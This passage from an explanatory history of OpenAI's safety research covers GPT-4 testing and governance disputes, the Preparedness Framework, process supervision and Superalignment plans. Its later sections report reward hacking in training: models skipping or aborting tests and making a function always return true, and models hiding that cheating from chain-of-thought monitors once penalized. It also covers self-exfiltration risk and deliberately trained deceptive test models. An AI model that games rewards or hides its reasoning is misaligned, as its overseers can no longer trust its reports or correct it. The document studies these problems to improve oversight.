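The method depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* warned that handing safety checks to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify the grader's biases. It also confirmed that OpenAI had used the method since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini. The method is one of the clearest cases of OpenAI's safety research changing its products, and it also made them more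 pleasant to use.

OpenAI credits John Schulman with overall leadership of GPT-4's reinforcement learning and alignment, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe with co-leading alignment, and Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang with co-leading refusals and model safety. Lama Ahmad ran the expert red-teaming, and Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger co-led the system card. Six of the 2024 paper's ten authors had worked on model safety for GPT-4.

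### Could testing delay a release?

Testing clearly changed GPT-4's behaviour, but its effect on the release date is harder to establish. OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because it worried about setting off a race in which companies lowered their safety standards. Six months is a long delay for a company with a finished model and impatient competitors, although some of the work also made GPT-4 a better product.

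OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months and running a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's would each reduce the acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway and published the prediction with it. The system card did not specify a level of risk at which the company would have held GPT-4 back.

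Microsoft, however, lists GPT-4 among the models formally reviewed by its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the two companies created procedures for the board in 2021, and it examined models above certain levels of capability before their first release.

Later accounts raise doubts about how consistently the companies used the safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal on a winter 2022 meeting where Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

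Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revisited the subject in The New Yorker in April 2026. They drew on memos compiled by senior staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow wrote that Toner had asked for the paperwork and found that "the most controversial features" lacked approval, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. This is evidence that Altman misinformed the directors about the reviews, but it does not show whether customers received the features before anyone had reviewed them.

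In the disputed India release, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without the safety board's clearance, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, according to Madhyamam Online. Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who co-led WebGPT, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

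Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained about disturbing replies from Bing's chatbot, Sydney, on 23 November 2022, while GPT-4's red-teaming was still under way. GPT-4 was officially released nearly four months later. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that its Indian tests had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models". It also denied to The New York Times that the tests had involved GPT-4, but after the New Yorker article appeared, it confirmed that they had.

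OpenAI's share of the blame is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Altman of allowing the test in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting. If OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft was mainly responsible for not seeking clearance, and the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell his own board. In either case, a joint review could not protect users when one partner went ahead without it.

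A third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version announced in November 2023. Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need to go through the safety board, but the company's top lawyer denied saying this. According to TokenFeed, Murati made sure the model went through the review anyway, and later testified under oath that Altman's statement about a GPT model was untrue. Mowshowitz thought there was a reasonable case for skipping the review, but objected to the alleged lie about the legal advice.

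Murati gave this testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the jury was not deciding whether the company had followed its safety procedures.

An outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 to a loss of trust, not to the board's concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI can cite this finding in its defense, but it is compatible with the later reports, because a director who does not think GPT-4 is dangerous may still object to being misled about who has approved it.

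### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's return. The framework set out in advance which results should stop a release, which GPT-4's system card had not done. OpenAI would test its most advanced models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and acting autonomously. It would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards.

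| Rating | What it meant for weapons such as biological agents | What OpenAI could do if the rating remained after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as much help as existing resources | Release the model |
| Medium | Meaningful help for experts in making a known threat | Release the model |
| High | Meaningful help for people with basic training, or help for an expert in developing a new threat | Continue development but not release |
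| Critical | Meaningful help for anyone, without further training, among other possibilities | Stop development |

The Preparedness team would run the tests, and a group of advisers from across the company would review them. OpenAI's leaders would make the decision, which the board could overturn. This gave safety staff a formal way to object, but left the decision with the people who wanted to launch the product. The board could intervene only if it knew what had happened, and in the disputes over GPT-4 the directors had lacked that information.

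OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, dropping the low and medium ratings and keeping high and critical. A model with high capability would need sufficient safeguards before release, and one with critical capability would need them during development too. The company tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. It removed persuasion from the list and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

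The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. A company has an obvious reason to want this exception, because if it holds back alone, it may lose customers without making the public much safer. But the exception weakens the framework under the competitive conditions that worried OpenAI before GPT-4's launch.

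In July 2025 OpenAI applied the framework's high rating for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a product that can use a web browser and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it treated the model as if it could, and the framework led it to add safeguards before it launched the product.

### Measuring help with biological threats

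The ratings require measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024. Half of the study's 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course.

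Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Participants worked on tasks covering the main stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The researchers measured how accurate, complete and original the answers were, how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks.

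Experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy, on a 10-point scale, than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 at most mildly improved people's ability to find this kind of information.

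The result does not rule out an effect from GPT-4. Splitting 100 people by experience and by access left only about 25 in each group, and the researchers used a stricter threshold for significance because they were testing several outcomes. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, objected that this correction was too strict for a safety study, where missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Measured accuracy and completeness were consistently higher with GPT-4, so a larger study might have confirmed the gains.

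The study also measured written answers rather than laboratory work, and someone with a better plan may still be unable to grow or handle a dangerous organism. On the other hand, the participants had only a few hours with the model and, unlike the chemist who tested GPT-4, could not connect it to specialised tools. The study is more useful for comparing later models with GPT-4 than for proving that GPT-4 was safe.

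### Less time for testing

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was an early test of the Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. One employee said they had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team said the tests were complete but the schedule had been too tight.

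When OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, it rated the model medium for persuasion and low for everything else. The framework allowed the release of models rated medium, so the hurried tests may have led to the right decision. But an announced launch date puts pressure on the people interpreting borderline results and leaves them no time to investigate unexpected ones.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days to examine new OpenAI models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can quickly cover thousands of known problems, but the tester who ordered a chemical with GPT-4's help had found a problem by trying something new.

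OpenAI has sometimes postponed a launch by a few weeks, at least partly for safety reasons. In June 2024 it delayed ChatGPT's new voice mode by a month, partly to improve its ability to detect and refuse certain content. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose parameters the public could download, saying that the company needed to run more safety tests. Nobody can recall such a model after release. OpenAI published it in August.

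### System cards after GPT-4

System cards became standard for OpenAI's major models, but the company has not always published them at launch. GPT-4o's appeared almost three months after the model's launch. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, to paying users on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February.

GPT-4.1, released to developers in April 2025, had no system card. OpenAI said it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the company's most advanced. This is consistent with a policy of testing mainly for new dangers, but a model can behave worse than its predecessor without being more capable. In May, OpenAI launched a web page with regularly updated safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The page included some of the missing figures, but not the discussion of risks and failures that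 had made GPT-4's card useful.

Other companies also published safety documents late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law makes it harder to omit a report or publish it months late, but it does not set a minimum time for testing.

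## Process supervision for mathematical reasoning, 2023

Mathematics is a convenient subject for research on judging AI outputs, because a program can compare a final answer with an answer key. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, is much harder to check. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. OpenAI used outcome supervision on school arithmetic in 2021, then compared the two methods on much harder problems in 2023.

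### Checking final answers, 2021

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. GPT-3 did badly on them, partly because it had no way to recover from a wrong step. From the trend across model sizes, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, to solve 80% of the problems through fine-tuning alone.

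OpenAI researchers trained a second model, a verifier, to recognize correct solutions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict the mark. On new problems, GPT-3 again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier was a kind of reward model, but people didn't have to judge the solutions used to train it once there was an answer key.

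When solutions are marked by final answer, one with two errors that cancel out counts as correct. The verifiers were easy to over-optimize. Results improved as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then got worse. The researchers thought that a larger search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, later studied this effect in the 2022 paper on over-optimization.

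### Marking every step

Researchers outside OpenAI were already interested in process supervision. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, argued for it in April 2022. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with outcome supervision on grade-school problems. Both methods produced similar numbers of wrong final answers, but process supervision needed less data.

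In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, more human feedback and harder problems. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 problems at high-school competition level. Solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had been pretrained but not trained with RLHF. The researchers trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and taught it to write one step per line.

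Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress towards the solution. A neutral step was acceptable but made no progress, and anything else was negative. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

The labellers stopped at the first negative step. For a wrong solution, outcome supervision shows only that there is a mistake, while process supervision also shows where the first one is. Labelling the later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret.

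Labellers had to be able to follow competition mathematics. In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that OpenAI ended up hiring many doctoral students in mathematics and physics, for whom the job was like being a teaching assistant at slightly higher pay. For the main phase of labelling, candidates had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

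Most of the solutions the researchers chose for labelling had the wrong final answer but a high rating from their current reward model. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was more informative than labelling obvious failures. The researchers collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds. In these rounds, 13% of the solutions reached the right answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

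OpenAI released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. After filtering, it contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The unfiltered release has 1,085,590 labels, including some that the researchers used only for quality control. To get enough different problems, they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested their models on the remaining 500.

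### Turning steps into a score

The process reward model learned to predict the label on each step. To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied the predictions:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pₜ is the probability that step t is correct, counting neutral steps as correct. The labels stop at the first mistake, so the model learns how likely a step is to be correct when all the earlier steps are correct. The product is therefore an estimate of the probability that the whole solution has no mistakes.

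The table uses invented probabilities to compare this score with another that the researchers tried, the probability of the weakest step.

| Step probabilities | Product | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Ten steps, each 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

One doubtful step gives the solution in the top row a low score under either rule. The product also ranks the ten-step solution below the three-step one, even though each of the ten steps is more likely to be correct, because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports little difference between the rules in practice, with 78.2% of test problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the weakest-step rule.

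For each test problem, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions, the reward model scored them all, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one. This is the best-of-n method from WebGPT, with a much larger n.

### Results

The researchers compared process supervision with an outcome reward model and a majority vote. They trained the outcome reward model in much the same way as the 2021 verifiers. The majority vote takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. The researchers also tested all three methods on recent American school exams and competitions, using 100 solutions per question. The questions had appeared after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected, so the model could not have memorized them.

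| Test | Process supervision | Outcome supervision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC competitions (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

On MATH, process supervision solved 29 more of the 500 problems than outcome supervision. On the three AP exams, outcome supervision did worse than majority voting. These exams are small, with 45 to 60 questions each, but process supervision came first on every test.

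The process model's lead over the outcome model on MATH grew as the reward models chose among more solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model's results got slightly worse with more solutions, as the 2021 verifiers' results had, while the process model's did not. The process model could also pick out a valid solution when few existed, as with simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which GPT-4 did correctly in only about one attempt in a thousand.

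The reward model still missed subtle mistakes. In a problem about two people exchanging coloured balls, GPT-4 counted five ways to end up with matching bags but overlooked that each case had two choices. The step looked reasonable, and the reward model accepted it.

### Why process supervision did better

The main comparison could not show whether step labels caused the improvement. The outcome model was trained on a random set of solutions about ten times the size of PRM800K, while the process model was trained on solutions chosen to be difficult. Some of the outcome model's training labels also marked bad reasoning as correct.

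To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues trained small models on identical sets of solutions. Having people label all of them in several ways would have cost too much, so the large process reward model did the labelling. The small models had used about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

| Label | Information it gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
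| Each step, up to the first mistake | Whether and where the reasoning fails | Best |
| One verdict on the reasoning as a whole | Whether the reasoning fails | Second |
| Final answer only | Whether the answer is right | Worst |

The difference between the bottom two rows shows the harm from rewarding bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and the difference between the top two shows the benefit of locating the mistake. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so labeling another attempt as wrong gives a reward model little information unless the model can work out where the error is.

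Step labels outperformed both alternatives at every amount of data the researchers tried. The lead was smaller with little data, which they thought explained why DeepMind had found process and outcome supervision about equal. Lightman suggested that with far more data, outcome supervision might close the part of the gap that came from locating mistakes.

These experiments treated the large model's labels as correct, much as the over-optimization study had treated its gold model. But the researchers checked the final results against the real answers, so a student model that copied the large model's errors would not have scored well.

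The researchers also used the small models to estimate how much choosing which solutions to label had reduced the labelling needed. Labelling mostly convincing wrong answers worked as well as labelling about 2.6 times as many random solutions. The estimate does not cover the repeated retraining in the real project. When the researchers tried that with the small models, training became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the results were no better.

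### A negative alignment tax?

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. Since process supervision also solved more problems, they concluded that it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the research, limited this conclusion to "at least in the math domain".

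The claim is well supported on performance but not on safety. Sounder reasoning was supposed to make the method safer, but in the main experiment the researchers graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers and did not report how often the reasoning was sound. It probably was sound more often, since the reward model was trained to find bad steps and Uesato and colleagues had found that process supervision reduced bad reasoning.

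Process supervision also cost more. Software can check final answers almost for free, whereas PRM800K required about a million judgments from people with advanced training. The alignment tax was therefore negative only if the cost of the labels is excluded. Labels would cost more for harder problems because fewer people could provide them. However, step labels also work for proofs, which have no final answer to check.

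OpenAI's announcement also went further than the experiment by saying that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. The researchers trained only the reward model with process supervision. They chose not to use reinforcement learning on the GPT-4 model that wrote the solutions, leaving that as a natural next step. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions did not change the model that wrote them, so the experiment did not show how well the reward model would withstand over-optimization in training.

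### MathGen and the purpose of the work

Lightman said the research came from MathGen, a team trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. The team's core questions included whether such models could do more than match patterns and whether they might one day solve unsolved problems. He discussed alignment near the end of the talk, as an exciting implication of results from the team's work on reasoning.

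Judged by its purpose, the project was mainly capabilities research. Safety researchers did contribute. Jan Leike was an author, along with Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, and the paper draws on earlier arguments about the dangers of rewarding outcomes. But its four primary authors were Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Yura Burda and Karl Cobbe. The project is therefore weak evidence of what a company gains by employing people whose main concern is safety.

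As with RLHF, a defender could reasonably argue that the purpose matters less than the effect. That argument depends on developers using process supervision to train their models, and on this making the models' reasoning more trustworthy.

The idea of process supervision would probably have developed in much the same way without OpenAI, because Ought had already argued for it and DeepMind had already tested it. OpenAI's distinctive contributions were a large experiment, which gave a clearer result than DeepMind's, and a free dataset. Few other groups could have paid for a million expert labels in 2023.

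### From MathGen to reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 94.8% of MATH problems with one attempt at each. The 2023 system needed 1,860 attempts per problem to reach 78.2% on its subset of MATH. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to notice its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck.

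The o1 announcement does not mention process supervision. The closest thing it describes is a "learned scoring function", which chose among 1,000 of o1's solutions to each problem on AIME, a difficult high-school math competition. This raised the score from 74% with a single attempt to 93%. OpenAI has not revealed whether the function scored individual steps or whole solutions. Even if it scored steps, that would not show that o1 was trained with process supervision, because OpenAI used the function to choose among finished solutions.

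Several people from the 2023 project went on to work on o1. OpenAI's list of the model's foundational contributors includes Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe and Sutskever, as well as Giambattista Parascandolo and Daniel Selsam, who had helped to assemble the mathematical text for the 2023 project. The MathGen team also continued. Alex Wei, who worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that he was a member.

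*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a later OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, suggests that o1's training took a different approach from MathGen's 2023 work. It explains that reinforcement learning for reasoning models searches for chains of thought that make a high-reward answer more likely. In this description, the reward depends on the answer, and the reasoning improves because it helps produce better answers. MathGen's work may have contributed experience, data and staff to o1, but there is no public evidence that o1's training used step-by-step rewards.

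### Why rewards for final answers were enough

Developers often call the newer approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem against the answer key, or runs tests on its code. These checks take few resources, so a model can make a huge number of attempts. Each reward carries less information than a set of step labels, but developers can make up for this with the number of attempts, much as Lightman had suggested for outcome reward models.

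A process reward model can also score steps wrongly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a model in training can learn to game these step scores, which brings back a weakness that checking final answers by program had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same problem, with a model raising its step scores without reasoning any better. The 2023 project avoided most of this risk by not training the model that wrote the solutions.

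Step scoring does not always transfer to harder problems, either. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically fail to generalize beyond GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models asked to criticize each step. Outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single step is right. For example, an AI agent may open the wrong file and still learn something useful from it.

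Researchers have continued to develop process supervision, mainly by trying to remove the need for human labellers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) generates step labels automatically, and *ScalePRM* (2025) trains process reward models without ground-truth answers, using additional computation to check solutions. Other researchers use formal verification tools, which can prove that a step is valid. Automation makes labels cheaper, but a model can still exploit errors in a learned reward model to score well.

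Final-answer rewards are enough to make models better at reasoning. But a model can still earn the reward in a way its developers did not intend, which is the problem process supervision was meant to solve.

### The case against training on the chain of thought

Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025 that one of OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models had exploited flaws in its reward during training, which is known as reward hacking. The model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests, but it found one way to quit before all the tests had run and another way to skip them. These two exploits spread to nearly all of the training tasks before the researchers fixed the flaws.

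The model often described what it was doing in its chain of thought. In one case it wrote that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the result by making a function always return true. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for such behaviour. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases involving the two tricks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. A weaker model could therefore help supervise a stronger one, provided the stronger model's reasoning was informative.

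The researchers tried penalizing a less advanced model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With a small amount of training, the model became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the reward does not differentiate between the two.

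Bowen Baker, who led this study, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The two papers' results are compatible because the earlier reward model judged whether a step of mathematics was valid, which can be checked from the text, whereas a monitor looking for bad intentions can find them only if the model's reasoning reveals them. The 2023 experiments also did not train the model that wrote the reasoning, so they could not have produced this effect. But the later study undermines the broader claim that rewarding an approved chain of thought is inherently safer, because the reward can make the reasoning look better without changing the behaviour.

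OpenAI had already taken this risk into account with o1. It said that if it wanted to monitor what the model was thinking, it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. It therefore showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, also citing competitive reasons. OpenAI does still shape the reasoning to some extent, and its *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training these models to reason explicitly about safety rules.

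Google has since published similar evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and cite it as an example of why Google does not penalize written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the model's safety card. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

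This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused them to stop in this one.

A rule against such penalties is easy to break by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic's mistakes of this kind make it harder to tell how well aligned its current models are, and that later models trained on the affected reasoning could inherit misleading habits. According to the critique, Anthropic relies little on monitoring the chain of thought when it assesses risk, so the incidents may not reflect the care it takes elsewhere.

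Developers who leave the reasoning alone to keep it readable may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model, a tradeoff Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several organizations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of monitoring as promising but fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

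Penalties are one threat to monitoring. Another is that a model may solve hard problems without writing out the steps, which leaves a monitor less to read, however carefully the developer has avoided training on the text. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote both the 2025 monitorability paper and Baker's study, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The monitorability paper had asked developers to measure and report how readable their models' reasoning is, and the European Union's code of practice makes this part of what they file with its AI Office.

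## The Superalignment team's plan and its outside grants, 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems, and OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's two leaders wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. OpenAI had no way to control such a system. Their plan, a bolder version of the one from August 2022, was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast amount of computing power, and have it work out how to align its successors.

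### Staff, computing power and deadline

Leike told AXRP that summer that the team had about 20 people. He expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than 100, because most of the growth would come from virtual researchers.

The team had grown out of the half of OpenAI's earlier alignment group that studied problems future systems might have. The other half had aligned the company's current models, including GPT-4. After ChatGPT's success, that job spread to many other teams and came to involve more than a hundred people, so by 2023 OpenAI's use of RLHF no longer depended on the small group that had developed it.

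OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it already had or had on order. The pledge was for the alignment problem as a whole, so other teams could use some of it. A listener of the 80,000 Hours podcast pointed out that this fixed amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. Leike thought it was better to compare the pledge with other spending on alignment, and he found it plausible that the pledge exceeded all of that spending combined. People later disputed whether OpenAI had kept the pledge.

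Leike also gave AXRP a rough timetable. By mid-2025 the team wanted to know which techniques could align an automated researcher. By mid-2026 it wanted to have mostly finished building one, if models were capable enough by then, which left a year to work on aligning superintelligence. The team would count the problem as solved only if its evidence also convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers. Leike said he would tell the public and argue for slowing down if the team failed while AI kept advancing, but the final decision on releasing a model belonged to OpenAI's board.

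### Training, validation and stress tests

The plan depended on distinguishing a system that avoids mistakes from one that avoids only the mistakes people would find. Leike wanted training methods that would produce the first kind. People could not give detailed feedback on the work of what might amount to millions of virtual researchers, so he planned to use scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help people judge the work. He intended to try every proposed version, including debate and task-splitting, and measure which worked best. The team also studied how a model trained on tasks that people can judge generalizes to tasks they can't. This became the subject of its first paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, in December 2023.

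Validation meant checking the trained model with methods not used in training, since a model trained on a test will pass it whether or not it is aligned. Interpretability was a natural candidate because if researchers found signs inside a model that it was planning to deceive them, they would know the training had failed. Leike warned against then training the model until the signs disappeared, because this would probably just make the interpretability tools useless. Baker and colleagues later saw something similar when they penalized a model for writing about cheating. Leike also hoped to train one model with scalable oversight and another with the generalization methods, then have each check the other's answers.

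Finally, the team would test its methods by deliberately training deceptive models and trying to catch them. The models would have harmless goals, such as secretly running a Python command that does nothing. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand. The team would also learn how much help a model needed to become a consistent liar. If it needed very little, ordinary training might produce such a model by accident.

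He worried more about not knowing how aligned a model was than about how to make it more aligned. Nobody would want to release a system that they knew was planning to take over. But he could imagine a company wanting to release a model that would earn a billion dollars a week while a few experts, still uneasy after each delay, could not prove that anything was wrong.

### Trusting the automated researcher

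Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised an objection from critics of the 2022 plan, who had argued that the abilities needed for alignment research would make an AI dangerous. By this argument, OpenAI would have to align the system before relying on its work, and if OpenAI could already do that, it was unclear what would be left for the system to solve.

Leike replied that aligning a system about as smart as the best human researchers is much easier than aligning superintelligence. The first automated researcher would work only on the next model, which he called GPT-N+1, and people would examine and publish its results before using them. If people could align a system as capable as themselves, that system should be able to align one slightly more capable, and so on. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours noted that this could fail at the first step if the first system were misaligned and nobody noticed,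 since every later model would depend on its advice. Leike agreed that this was one of the central problems.

He also thought the system would not need long-term goals. It could do small tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, and its developers could combine these into a research programme. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that developers could put the project's aims in the prompt and have people judge each suggestion right away, instead of rewarding the system years later for the outcome. He cited OpenAI's success with process supervision in mathematics but admitted it was unclear whether this approach could compete with training on final results. Reasoning models have since improved mainly through rewards for final results, which weakens this part of his reply.

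Another question was whether models would become dangerous before they became useful for research. Leike was most concerned about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the company's computers by breaking through security or persuading an employee to help. He proposed measuring this ability and comparing it with the model's usefulness for research. In 2023 GPT-4 could not do this. The team had also tried to get its help with research, and had fine-tuned it on alignment data, but it "just wasn't that useful".

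Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the chance of meeting the harder target of success within four years at 15%. When Wiblin asked for the best arguments against his approach, Leike suggested that automated research might come too late to help, and that working at a company with products to launch created competing incentives. He still considered AI companies among the best places for the work. His team had been able to experiment with GPT-4 before its release and knew its weaknesses firsthand.

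### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

OpenAI's alignment researchers had already tried to automate one kind of research, working out what each neuron in a language model responds to. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each token the model reads. Interpretability researchers used to examine neurons one at a time, which is impractical for large models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2.

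*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and recorded each neuron's activations. GPT-4 was given the 20 texts that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a short explanation, such as "references to Canada". GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in some new text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

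The table shows how this works for one neuron and two possible explanations, using invented numbers.

| | The | Toronto | team | lost | again | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Prediction from "Canada" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Prediction from "sport" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.34 |

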